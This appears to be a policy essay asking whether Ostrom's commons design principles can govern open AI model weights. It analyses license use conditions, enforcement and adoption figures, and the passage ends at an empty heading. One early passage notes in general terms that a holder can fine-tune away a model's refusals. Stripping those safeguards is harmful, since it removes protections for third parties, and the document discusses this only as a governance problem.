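# Governing open model weights as a commons with enforceable use conditions

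## Open weights, use conditions and the theory of the commons

Open weights are the trained parameters of an AI model that its developer has published for others to download, run and modify. Many developers attach a license. Some licenses forbid particular uses, such as harassment or unlawful surveillance, and some reserve certain kinds of business to the developer. Villages have used similar arrangements for centuries, letting many households share a pasture or canal provided they kept to the rules. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) compared places where such rules had lasted to find what they had in common. Her findings can help us assess whether conditions on a model's weights could last too.

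### What a weights file is

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with the text a user types in. During training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of what comes next. The developer then saves the weights in one or more files. Anyone who has those files and a powerful enough computer can run the model without connecting to the developer, who cannot see what users ask or what the model answers.

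The holder can also change the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, alters the numbers and so the model's behavior. Other techniques shrink a model to fit a cheaper machine or combine it with another model. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests also comes from training and is stored in the same numbers, so a holder can train it away. *Beyond the binary*, a policy report on open-weight models from the Centre for Future Generations, warns of this and adds that nobody can contain such models after release.

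A company that serves its model only over the internet keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers send text in and get text back. The company can log requests, block some of them, close an account, or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes its weights has none of these powers over the copies on other people's disks. Taking down the download page stops new downloads from that page, but every existing copy works as well as the original and can be copied again.

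How much this matters depends partly on how good the published models are. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 edition found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when the weights are open.

Developers attach use conditions both to limit harmful uses and to protect revenue. Although a developer cannot take back a released file, it may want to put a prohibition on record at release, to discourage harmful uses and to have grounds for acting against any that come to light. Other conditions protect revenue by, for instance, barring commercial use or requiring large companies to negotiate separately, so that a rival cannot sell the model without paying the developer. Every copy can carry the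 license label even if nobody obeys the license, and a large firm with lawyers may honor a commercial term that an anonymous harasser has never read. Assessing whether a license works therefore means checking separately whether the label survives, whether recipients honor the commercial terms, and whether anything prevents the harmful uses.

### Hardin's pasture

The best-known argument about shared resources is pessimistic. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) imagines a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails.

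Hardin's main subject was population growth, but he applied the same reasoning to overfishing and pollution. For food and land, his remedy was private property or something like it. Air and water are hard to fence, so for those he proposed coercive laws or taxes, which he described as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected." He had no faith in appeals to conscience. He argued that asking people to act responsibly without any substantial sanction was an attempt to get something for nothing, and that it rewarded whoever ignored the request. The same objection applies to a license clause that no one enforces.

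Ostrom set the story out as a game between two herders, and the payoffs show what enforcement has to achieve. The meadow can feed *L* animals. A herder who cooperates grazes *L*/2, and one who defects grazes as many as are profitable. If both cooperate, each earns 10. If both defect, each earns 0. If only one defects, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Defecting earns a herder one unit more whatever the neighbor does (11 against 10, or 0 against −1), so both defect and earn nothing.

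If an outside authority fines every defector 2 units, defecting against a cooperative neighbor yields 9 and cooperating yields 10, so the incentive to defect disappears. Ostrom objected that this solution assumes an authority that costs nothing and makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that the authority fines a defector with probability *y* and mistakenly fines a cooperator with probability *x*. With her payoffs, cooperation is then the better choice only if 2(*y* − *x*) > 1, which means the chance of fining a defector must exceed the chance of fining a cooperator by more than 50 percentage points. For a fine of any size *F*, the condition is *F*(*y* − *x*) > 1. A heavier fine can therefore make up for poor detection, but no fine is large enough if the authority cannot tell defectors from cooperators at all, because *y* then equals *x*.

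### Ostrom's reply

Herders and irrigators, unlike the prisoners in the textbook dilemma, can often talk to each other and change the rules they face. Ostrom thought that writers who prescribed either state control or private ownership had wrongly assumed that the model's limits applied to real users. Later work supported part of this view. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), Ostrom reported that letting participants communicate reduced overharvesting, contrary to what game theory predicted. She added that large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world challenge the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than their users do.

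Ostrom's reply to Hardin also depends on the distinction between open access and a commons. A common-pool resource is one from which it is hard to exclude people and whose use by one person leaves less for others. (Whether a weights file meets the second condition is disputed, since copying it uses nothing up.) Under open access, anyone may take from such a resource and no rule limits the taking. In a commons, a defined group holds the resource and has rules for its use. Hardin's pasture "open to all" was under open access, whereas the pastures Ostrom studied had members and kept outsiders off. She did not think a boundary was enough by itself, because a closed group can still overgraze its own land. The group also needs rules about how much each member takes and some way of enforcing them.

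### The eight design principles

Her long-lived cases were mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan, irrigated districts (*huertas*) in eastern Spain, and irrigation societies (*zanjeras*) in the Philippines. Their specific rules differed a great deal. What they shared, she proposed, was a set of eight more general conditions, the last of which applies only to larger systems. In plain words, with a detail from the field for each:

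1. It is clear who may use the resource and where the resource ends. The residents of Törbel, a Swiss village, signed articles in 1483 under which an outsider who bought land there gained no right to the common alpine pasture.
2. The rules fit the place, and what people take is in proportion to what they put in. Alicante, which has had a storage dam since 1594, auctions water by the hour; Valencia, for centuries without one, gave farms their turns in a fixed order. In one Philippine federation, the three societies that supplied 48 percent of the labor and materials received 55 percent of the water.
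3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. A full share in a *zanjera* carries one vote, along with land to farm and days of work to perform.
4. Somebody watches the resource and its users, and the watchers are users themselves or answer to them. Under a rotation like Valencia's, the farmer next in line waits at the canal and has every reason to notice a neighbor who runs over time.
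5. Penalties start small and rise. In the Japanese villages, mounted "detectives" might settle an occasional offense for some cash or sake. Serious cases could end in ostracism or banishment.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Valencia's water court has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral, without lawyers, and decides on the spot.
7. Governments do not contest the users' right to make their own rules. Alicante shows the opposite: the crown took over its dam in 1739 and kept it for a century, and after its return in 1840 the farmers waited another 25 years to choose their own officers.
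8. In larger systems, small groups sit inside bigger ones. Nine *zanjeras* in the Philippines look after their own finances, while a board of their leaders decides when to rebuild the river dam they share, which in some years washes away three or four times.

Ostrom called the list speculative and declined to say that the principles were necessary conditions. She had also picked her cases because they had endured. Her account of how monitoring and small penalties support each other makes the list more than a catalog. The best evidence for that account comes from the books of fines kept in Castellón, a *huerta* organized much like Valencia's. Guards and farmers there brought cases that led to 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, each a few pennies at most. She estimated that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally, or roughly 25,000 chances in all, against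 200 recorded thefts, a rate of 0.8 percent. Guards must have missed some thefts, but even four times as many would put the rate near 3 percent.

Fines of pennies could be enough because of what Ostrom called "quasi-voluntary compliance," a term borrowed from Margaret Levi's work on taxpayers. People follow a rule as long as they believe it achieves something and see others following it. Each small, visible penalty reassures the other users that they are not the only ones obeying. It also does some harm to the offender's reputation, which in a village may hurt more than losing the money. All of this depended on users who farmed the same plots year after year, beside the same neighbors, and expected their grandchildren to do likewise.

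### How well the principles have held up

Twenty years later, in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies that had explicitly or implicitly tested the principles. From the detailed studies they coded 77 cases of communities managing a resource, splitting three of the principles in two to do so. Where the sources allowed, they recorded whether management had succeeded over the long term and whether each principle was present. A case counts in favor of a principle if the community had it and succeeded, or lacked it and failed.

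| Principle, as coded by Cox and colleagues | Cases with data | In favor | Against | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear user boundaries | 63 | 53 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 1B. Clear resource boundaries | 42 | 29 | 13 | 2.2 |
| 2A. Rules fit local conditions | 30 | 25 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 2B. Benefits match contributions | 22 | 20 | 2 | 10.0 |
| 3. Users help change the rules | 49 | 36 | 13 | 2.8 |
| 4A. Monitors exist | 63 | 50 | 13 | 3.8 |
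| 4B. Monitors are, or answer to, users | 38 | 35 | 3 | 11.7 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 36 | 25 | 11 | 2.3 |
| 6. Cheap dispute resolution | 42 | 32 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 7. Right to organize | 51 | 35 | 16 | 2.2 |
| 8. Nested groups | 51 | 34 | 17 | 2.0 |

Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones, and all but the last had a statistically significant association with success at the 5 percent level. The monitoring rows are the most informative, since ten communities failed despite having monitors, but only one failed with monitors who belonged to the community or answered to it. The evidence for graduated sanctions was weaker than their fame might suggest, since four communities succeeded without them and seven failed with them.

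Cox and colleagues left five principles unchanged and proposed permanently dividing each of the other three in two. They would separate boundaries around users from boundaries around the resource, and fit with local conditions from the match between benefits and contributions. They would also divide monitoring into watching the users and watching the state of the resource, which differs from how they had coded it.

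These are correlations, and in some of them the causation may run the other way. One of the reviewed studies, of 95 forests in India, found guards more often where the forest was in poor condition, apparently because villagers hired them once it had begun to decline. The coding relied on each study's own judgments, and many cases had no entry for several principles. The three reviewers worked at Ostrom's university and thanked her for comments, so the review is not fully independent, though they published their counts and gave the critics a good deal of space.

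Cox and colleagues report two criticisms that bear directly on model weights. The first is from several scholars who doubt that principles drawn from villages apply to much larger systems. Cox and colleagues thought some of the principles plausibly would, but their data included no large systems, so they could not test this. The second is from Singleton and Taylor, who argued that the principles are secondary. In their view, the successful cases shared a community of people vulnerable to one another, and such a community can produce good rules and keep them. If they are right, copying the rules without the community will not achieve much.

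### The test for a file anyone can copy

*A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) turns the principles into questions for groups that pool data, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) restates each one for AI, including model weights. Both start from a group that governs something together, but a developer that posts weights usually writes the conditions alone, and the people who download them may never know of each other. A license adds rules to what would otherwise be an open-access resource like Hardin's pasture, but it does not necessarily provide members, monitors or a court.

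For each principle, the questions are whether it can be met for a file that anyone can copy, who would have to do the work, and whether meeting it would preserve the license label, secure the commercial terms or prevent a harmful use.

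## Whether model weights behave like a shared resource

Grass eaten by one cow is gone for the others, and the villages Ostrom studied made their rules with that in mind. Downloading a weights file leaves just as much for everyone else. Ostrom's eight principles come from places where overuse was the danger, so it matters whether users of open weights can deplete anything.

### What kind of good a weights file is

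In *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (2003), Ostrom and the librarian Charlotte Hess sorted goods by the two attributes that define a common-pool resource.

| | Use subtracts little | Use subtracts a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to exclude people | Public goods: sunsets, common knowledge | Common-pool resources: irrigation systems, libraries |
| Easy to exclude people | Club goods: country clubs, day-care centers | Private goods: doughnuts, personal computers |

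A model that a company offers only over the internet is close to a club good, because the company can turn customers away. Publishing the weights makes the model a public good, because the developer can no longer keep people out and each copy still leaves no less for others. However, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that the most capable models are in practice "impure public goods" or club goods, because they are useless without expensive computers to run them. They compare such models to a free library that has grown so large that readers must hire a guide to find a book.

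Hess and Ostrom's table lists libraries as common-pool resources, although reading a book does not use up its ideas. To explain this, they distinguish between an idea, the artifact that carries it (a book or a computer file), and the facility that stores artifacts and makes them available. Many people can use a digital artifact at once, but a facility costs money to run and deteriorates without maintenance. A weights file is an artifact in this sense, and a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face that distributes models, is a facility. Of the two, only the hub is much like an irrigation canal, which also needs money and upkeep.

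Four years later, Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, called most types of knowledge "relatively nonsubtractive" and observed that useful knowledge does more good the more people share it. They still called it a commons because they used the word for any shared resource vulnerable to social dilemmas, in which choices that suit each person leave the group worse off. The typical threats they listed were enclosure (private control of what people used to share), pollution and degradation, and failure to sustain the resource. They too left open whether the design principles, which they described as findings about small, homogeneous systems, apply to something as large as the knowledge commons. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, accepted the comparison with traditional commons but insisted that the knowledge commons is "fundamentally different."

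A limit on grazing leaves more grass for the other herders, but a ban on some use of a model leaves no more of the model for anybody. A use condition on weights therefore has to be justified by the harm it prevents or the revenue it protects. If the banned use was harmless, the ban is a plain loss. Hess and Ostrom mention a version of this problem in biomedical research, where too many intellectual property rights leave a resource underused. The legal scholar Michael Heller called this an "anticommons".

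### What can run down

In *Constructing Commons in the Cultural Environment* (2010), the legal scholars Michael Madison, Brett Frischmann and Katherine Strandburg adapted Ostrom's case-study method to information. They started from the Maine lobster fishery, where the fishermen's own rules determine who gets the lobsters, and looked for similar arrangements among people who share knowledge. Their examples include the Linux operating system, Wikipedia and the Associated Press, whose member newspapers pooled their reporting. All have rules about who may contribute or how people may use the result.

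Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison, in *The Knowledge Commons Framework*, later listed how knowledge commons differ from fisheries and forests. Somebody has to create knowledge before anyone can share it. Its boundaries are "built rather than found," by law, secrecy or custom. Using knowledge does not deplete it, but producing it takes time and money, which are limited.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, compared the model cards of parent models with those of derivatives made by training, merging or compressing them. Model cards are the pages on which developers describe a model, its abilities and its uses. The study reports that the parent's card was on average about twice as long, a difference of some 5,000 characters, and that about 30 percent of derivatives' cards contained phrases indicating that software had generated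 them. A short card may be reasonable if readers can consult the parent's, which remains available and is not degraded when others build on the model. The problem, to the extent there is one, is that people contribute too little new documentation. A duty to document would address that, but a use restriction such as a ban on harassment would not.

Hosting is scarce in a more ordinary way, because a processor busy with one person's request cannot take another's, and storage and bandwidth cost money. Tan and colleagues put monthly downloads of a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, at six million in May 2025. But hubs and cloud companies can meter what they supply and charge for it, so they do not need communal rules to prevent overuse. The heaviest users are also not necessarily the harmful ones, since a law-abiding company that runs a model all day uses far more capacity than a fraudster who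 needs one recording.

Misuse could more plausibly deplete goodwill, meaning developers' willingness to keep publishing weights and governments' willingness to let them. On August 25, 2025, Microsoft published a text-to-speech model that can produce 90 minutes of conversation in up to four voices. By September 4 the company had taken it down. According to a notice dated the next day in the *VibeVoice* (2025) repository, it did so because it had discovered people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent." The notice does not describe those uses.

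People who had done nothing wrong also lost the official release, but they could still get the model. The company had published it under the MIT license, which allows almost any use, and volunteers had a backup online by September 4. Their project, vibevoice-community (2025), has since added tools for fine-tuning. Another user put the larger version's weights back on Hugging Face with the original Microsoft Research model card.

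The episode may have had more effect on later releases. That December the company published a smaller speech model with a fixed set of voices, in a format that kept users from readily substituting a recording of someone else. Microsoft (2025) said this made the model respond faster and reduced the risk of deepfakes, and invited anyone who wanted a different voice to contact the company. The volunteers noted that the new model could no longer clone voices. Goodwill can therefore diminish, though here the loss affected the terms of future releases and had little effect on the copies already in circulation.

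### The case for classing weights as a commons

Garrido-Merchán goes further than Hess and Ostrom by treating five layers of AI as commons: data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. Garrido-Merchán rates how well developed the existing institutions are for each layer under each of the eight principles, giving forty ratings in all. To count as a commons, a resource need only be "subtractable in some governance-relevant dimension."

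Electricity and processors are clearly rival resources, but the argument that weights are too is strained. Garrido-Merchán grants that weights are non-rival once released, but finds rivalry in two other places. The first is the developer's choice of whether to offer a model as a service, release it to approved applicants or release it to everyone. But one party holds that choice, and users do not deplete it. The second is information about the data, labor and computing that went into a model. This information is scarce because developers withhold it, and downloading the weights does not make it scarcer.

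The evidence on models is also thin. Apart from indexes that score developers on how much they disclose, it comes largely from one project, BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience, an open scientific collaboration, trained it on a public supercomputer and released it under a Responsible AI License, which forbids listed harmful uses. Garrido-Merchán rates BLOOM strong on boundaries, collective choice and monitoring. But monitoring here means model cards and disclosure scores, which let the public watch the developer, whereas the guards in Ostrom's irrigation districts watched the people using the water. The taxonomy contains no data on what people who downloaded BLOOM did with it.

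The column for graduated sanctions is one of the two emptiest regions of Garrido-Merchán's grid, because most AI commons have no sanction milder than exclusion. Garrido-Merchán also lists the enforceability of licenses like BLOOM's as an open problem. The offense under discussion is free-riding, or taking from a shared resource without contributing to it. A license like BLOOM's instead prohibits certain harms, so a person can obey it while contributing nothing. None of the five failure modes in the taxonomy is a user harming a third party. Garrido-Merchán describes the grid as "a map, not a measurement," and classes a bare release of weights as open access, so most models that carry use conditions fall outside the category of commons.

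### Two games

Adapting Ostrom's game between two herders shows exactly what changes when the resource is a model. In the adapted game, two users hold copies of the same weights. Ordinary use is worth 10 to each user. Misuse, such as cloning a stranger's voice to defraud the stranger's parents, brings the misuser 1 more and causes a loss of 11 to people outside the group. The temptation and the total losses are the same as in the herders' game.

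| | Herder A | Herder B | Total, pasture | User A | User B | Outsiders | Total, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the rules | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Only A breaks them | 11 | −1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | −11 | 10 |
| Both break them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 | −22 | 0 |

The games differ in who is harmed. When herder A overgrazes, herder B's payoff drops from 10 to −1, whereas user B's payoff stays at 10 when user A commits fraud.

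Suppose A is about to break the rules, and B can keep watch at a cost of 2 and will stop A with probability *p*. If B is a herder, watching saves B 11*p* on average, so it is worthwhile when *p* is above about 18 percent. A user of the model would save nothing by watching, whatever *p* is, and would still bear the cost of 2. Outsiders would gain 11*p* from stopping A, but they would struggle to do so because they do not know that A has the model, cannot see A's computer, and may learn that they were targets only after the money is gone.

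The payoffs also bear on who should write the rules. Agreeing to an enforced limit raises each of two herders' payoffs from 0 to 10, whereas agreeing to an enforced ban on misuse lowers each of two users' payoffs from 11 to 10. If downloaders could amend a license, as Ostrom's third principle would suggest, and voted purely out of self-interest, they might remove the clause that protects strangers.

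Most real users don't want to defraud anybody, and many would report a fraud out of decency. But reporting would then depend on decency, whereas on the canals of Valencia it depended on self-interest, so Hardin's doubts about appeals to conscience apply.

Commercial terms look more like the pasture. If a company sells access to a model without the license it needs, the licensor bears the loss, knows the terms, and has good reason to look for violators. A competitor that paid for a license also has reason to report one that did not. License labels fall in between, because someone who builds on a model with a missing or wrong label may unknowingly break its terms. This gives later users some interest in the labels being right.

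### Would users watch to save open releases?

The game leaves out goodwill, and a defender of the commons approach could say that B stands to lose it. If A's fraud makes the news, developers may publish less or legislators may restrict what they publish, leaving B without the next model.

Whether this gives B a reason to watch depends on how many other users there are. Suppose future releases are worth 100 to each of a million users, and one more serious misuse raises the chance of losing them by one in a million. Suppose also that watching takes effort equivalent to a loss of 2 and prevents the misuse half the time. One user's watching is then worth 50 to all the users together, 25 times the effort it takes, but only 0.00005 to the watcher (0.5 × 0.000001 × 100), so no user gains overall by watching.

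*Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* points out that monitoring and punishing rule-breakers produce a public good, from which people benefit whether or not they helped, so the effort to solve one dilemma creates another. Villages overcame this second dilemma partly because each family received a large share of the benefit and could easily watch its neighbors. People who download the same file in different countries each receive a small share and cannot easily watch one another.

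Users sometimes protect an arrangement of this kind. Madison and colleagues describe the fans of "jambands" such as the Grateful Dead, who record concerts and share the recordings. Copying a recording uses nothing up, and the bands encourage it on conditions they set. Fans generally agree not to interfere with sales of the bands' own concert recordings, and the fan communities police the conditions. They presumably know that a band could withdraw its permission. The case is encouraging, but these fans belong to communities built around the bands and are protecting people they admire, and the condition is a commercial one. When the makers of VibeVoice in effect withdrew their permission, the response on record was to save copies.

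### Making outsiders members

The other way to fix the game is to include the people who bear the harm. Strandburg and colleagues' standard questions include how nonmembers interact with a commons and what harms it imposes on others. A group governing a model could give seats to victims' organizations or to a public body, which would change the vote. If both users misuse the model, outsiders lose 22 and the users gain 2 between them, so the outsiders could compensate both users for accepting the ban and still be much better off.

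A seat would not let anyone see what happens on A's computer. Victims can come forward afterward, often with the fake recording or image, so they would be useful for reporting misuse but poorly placed to monitor for it. Potential victims are also hard to identify. The residents of Törbel could list who had rights in their pasture, but a cloned voice might deceive nearly anybody with a telephone. Some agency or association would have to represent these people, and it would need its own incentive to do so.

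As a different route to public membership, Tan and colleagues propose that governments, universities and nonprofits that answer to the public host and maintain models themselves. A public host could monitor requests on its own machines and act on what it saw, but anyone could avoid this monitoring by running a private copy.

### Which principles carry over

Three of the eight principles do not depend on the resource being able to run out. Low-cost ways to settle disputes, governments that respect a group's right to make rules, and small governing bodies nested inside larger ones could be as useful for weights as for water, provided some group exists to use them.

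The idea of a boundary has to be adapted for model weights because they have no natural edge, as a meadow does. A developer has to create one by deciding who receives the file or by relying on the facilities where people obtain and run it. Rules for using the weights can still fit the circumstances. The related idea that people should take in proportion to what they contribute makes sense for documentation and hosting costs but is irrelevant to fraud.

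Collective choice needs the most change, partly because downloaders start with few rights. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* distinguishes between the rights to enter a resource and take from it, and the rights to manage it and exclude others. In studies of fisheries, irrigation systems, forests and groundwater, the groups that developed strict boundaries, monitoring and graduated sanctions tended to hold all four rights. People who download weights can use and modify their own copies, but they usually have no say over the license or over who else gets the model. If they gained a say, people who never download anything would need one too, because of the voting problem in the second game.

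Part of the case for graduated sanctions still applies to model weights. A small penalty for a first offense makes sense if the offender may have misread the terms. In Castellón, though, penalties of a few pennies also reassured irrigators that their neighbors were not taking water at their expense. Someone using a model loses nothing directly from another user's fraud, and so has less need of that reassurance.

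Monitoring by the users themselves becomes unreliable when the aim is to protect outsiders. This is a serious drawback, because user monitoring had the best record of any principle in the review by Cox and colleagues. The licensor, hubs, companies that run models for others or public authorities would have to do the monitoring instead, and a legal right to forbid a use does not give them the means to detect it. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* describes a similar problem in many developing countries that nationalized forests and fisheries local people had managed. The local rules frequently lost their legal standing, governments often lacked the money and staff to monitor users or keep anyone out, and resources that had been under village rules became, in practice, open to all.

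## How use conditions are written into model licenses

Some developers list the forbidden uses in the license itself. Others, including Meta, keep the list in a separate document that the license makes binding by reference. Alibaba has published forbidden uses for its Qwen models, but most of those models carry Apache 2.0, a standard permissive license with no such list. The choice affects whether recipients must pass the rules on and what the developer can do when someone breaks them.

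### How the licenses began

Permissive licenses let people use software for anything. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the proposal of more restrictive licenses for AI to 2018. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Danish Contractor and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea and suggested using copyright and contract law to control how people use a released model. McDuff and colleagues present two reasons for such licenses. AI changes faster than legislation, and small research teams that cannot afford a custom agreement often have to choose between releasing a model without restrictions and not releasing it.

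BigScience issued its RAIL license for BLOOM on May 19, 2022. The license allowed users to redistribute the model, but they kept asking whether they could. Meta had released models such as OPT-175B under licenses that restricted harmful uses but also limited the models to research. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, this confusion led to the name OpenRAIL. "Open" means that anyone may use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, as long as the same uses remain forbidden. The "M" in RAIL-M stands for "model."

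### One license, clause by clause

Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the research group CompVis helped develop, came out under CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (August 22, 2022), an adaptation of the BLOOM license. The Stable Diffusion license begins much like an open-source license, with a perpetual, worldwide, free and irrevocable copyright license and a similar patent license. Both are subject to the rest of the document.

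The license defines derivatives and distribution broadly. A derivative can be a fine-tuned copy or a new model trained on the original's outputs to perform similarly. Distribution includes offering the model over the internet without handing over the file. The licensor claims no rights in the images people make, but nobody may use those images in ways the license forbids.

An attachment lists eleven forbidden uses. The first is breaking any applicable law, and several others, such as defamation and the exploitation of minors, are already illegal in many places. The list also bans some uses that the law often allows, including giving medical advice and generating information for law enforcement or asylum decisions. Repeating existing law can be useful when a file crosses borders. BigCode, the project behind the code-generating model StarCoder, justifies its own list on the grounds that national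 laws differ but the contractual restrictions are the same everywhere.

The flow-down clause is meant to keep the list of forbidden uses attached to the model. Anyone who shares the model or a derivative must include the list "as an enforceable provision" in the agreement that governs it, tell recipients about the list, and provide a copy of the license. The other terms are negotiable, so a company can sell a fine-tuned version under its own contract if that contract includes the prohibitions. This resembles copyleft, the rule in some open-source licenses that modified versions must stay under the same license, except that here only the prohibitions have to carry over.

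It is less clear who can enforce the use conditions. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) imagines that a company improves a BigScience model and somebody uses the improved version to harass a person online. Mitchell could not tell from the license whether the victim or BigScience could sue, whether the company had to, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing. Under the license, recipients also "shall require" their own users to comply. Mitchell thought a lawyer could argue that this means adding a sentence to a contract or that it means taking violators to court.

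The license specifies no consequence for using the model in a forbidden way. Its only termination provision ends the patent license of a user who brings a patent suit over the model. A licensor could argue that permission "subject to" certain terms does not extend to people who ignore them, but that argument is hard to reconcile with the word "irrevocable." BigCode made its later license for StarCoder firmer by leaving out "irrevocable," making compliance an explicit condition of the grant, and stating that the document is a contract as well as a copyright and patent license.

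In Paragraph 7, the licensor claims the most power over users. It reserves the right to restrict violators "remotely or otherwise," to update the model electronically and to change the model's output through updates. Users must also make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The clause provides no way to restrict or update a downloaded copy. BigCode acknowledges in its FAQ that its model has no built-in mechanism for remote restriction, although a host can revoke a customer's access key.

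Stability AI's *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), dated three months after the first version, omits the duty to update, as does the StarCoder license. Both still reserve the right to restrict use remotely.

### The terms of Meta, Google and Alibaba

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) states that it binds anyone who clicks "I Accept" or uses the weights. It incorporates an acceptable use policy, which Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) defines as a developer's policy on how people can and cannot use a model. Websites and public computers had such policies long before AI developers did.

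Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* is much longer than the Stable Diffusion list and covers military uses, spam and the operation of critical infrastructure. It also forbids intentionally removing safety measures, so training away the model's refusals would probably be a breach even if the user did nothing further. Individuals and companies based in the European Union receive no license to the Llama 4 models that handle images as well as text, whatever their intended use, but they may use products built on those models.

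The license also protects Meta's business. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need separate permission. Anyone who uses Llama to improve another model and then distributes that model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. This rule advertises the brand, but it also lets people see which models were developed using Llama, as long as developers comply.

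Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the Gemma models before version 4, are closer to OpenRAIL and have a flow-down clause in nearly the same words. They also let Google restrict, remotely or otherwise, any use it "reasonably believes" violates them.

Both companies may terminate the license for any breach, after which the user must delete the weights. Neither license provides a smaller penalty for a first breach or gives the company a way to confirm the deletion.

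Alibaba's *Model Governance* forbids using "Qwen products and service" for fraud, unauthorized surveillance and other harms. It lists warnings, content removal, account limits, suspension and legal action as penalties. The penalties escalate, as Ostrom's fifth principle recommends, but most of them can only be applied to an account, and a person can run a downloaded Qwen model without one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither Qwen's model cards nor its licensing terms mention the policy. It also argues that the rights granted by Apache 2.0 are too broad to allow such a policy.

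| Terms | Forbidden uses | Duty when sharing the model | Stated consequence of misuse | Remote restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Eleven, attached | Impose them on recipients | None | Right reserved |
| BigCode OpenRAIL-M | Fourteen, attached | Impose them or equivalent terms | Compliance is a condition of the grant | Right reserved |
| Llama 4 | Separate policy, part of the license | Provide a copy of the license | Termination and deletion | Not mentioned |
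| Gemma before version 4 | Separate policy, part of the license | Impose them on recipients | Termination and deletion | Right reserved |
| Qwen under Apache 2.0 | Separate policy, outside the license | None concerning uses | Mainly action against accounts | Through Alibaba's own service |

### How many models carry such terms

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026. They found acceptable use policies on 106, or 21.2 percent, while 307 had permissive licenses. The 21.2 percent excludes Qwen models because nothing that comes with them mentions Qwen's acceptable use policy. Qwen models made up 19.2 percent of the sample, so including them would raise the share to 40.4 percent. The lower figure is the better guide to what users are told.

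McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, analyzed 1.7 million model repositories on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a license. Of the licensed repositories, 12.1 percent had behavioral-use licenses and 61.5 percent had open-source licenses. Because most repositories had no license, behavioral-use licenses covered fewer than 5 percent of the total.

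Earlier studies measured the rise of RAIL licenses. *The Growth of responsible AI licensing* (Keller and Bonato, 2023) found that OpenRAIL's share of licensed repositories grew from 0.5 to 7 percent in about four months. McDuff and colleagues (2024) reported somewhat higher shares for the same months and 24 percent a year later.

| Date | Source | Licenses or policies counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
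| September 2022 | Keller and Bonato | OpenRAIL | Licensed repositories | 0.5% |
| September 2022 | McDuff and colleagues | RAIL | Licensed repositories | 1% |
| January 2023 | Keller and Bonato | OpenRAIL | Licensed repositories | 7% |
| January 2023 | McDuff and colleagues | RAIL | Licensed repositories | 10% |
| January 2024 | McDuff and colleagues | RAIL | 174,163 licensed repositories | 24.0% |
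| May 2025 | McDuff and colleagues | All behavioral-use licenses | About 650,000 licensed repositories | 12.1% |
| January 2026 | Chae and colleagues | Acceptable use policies, without Qwen | 500 most-downloaded models | 21.2% |

The two figures for January 2023 may differ because Keller and Bonato counted only the "Open" licenses, or because the counts were made on different days in a period of fast growth. The drop after January 2024 is larger than it looks because the 24 percent excludes 3,566 repositories under the Llama 2 license. With them the share was about 26 percent, so it more than halved by May 2025. The number of repositories still rose, from about 45,000 to roughly 79,000, but the number of models under other licenses grew faster. McDuff and colleagues write in the 2025 study that adoption is clearly continuing, which is true of the number but not of the share. McDuff and Contractor,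 who did some of this counting, also have a stake in the idea because they were among those who proposed it in 2022.

Repository counts also exaggerate how many people have decided to restrict their models. In January 2024, text-to-image models were the most common type under behavioral-use licenses, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to Stable Diffusion adopting such a license. Anyone who publishes a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion has to keep the restrictions, so that one licensing decision in August 2022 can account for thousands of labels. RAIL was the second most common license category by repositories but the fourth by downloads. The policies on the most-downloaded models in 2026 came mostly from a few companies with their own licenses.

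All these figures measure labels and documents. None of them measures how many users complied.

### What licensors choose to forbid

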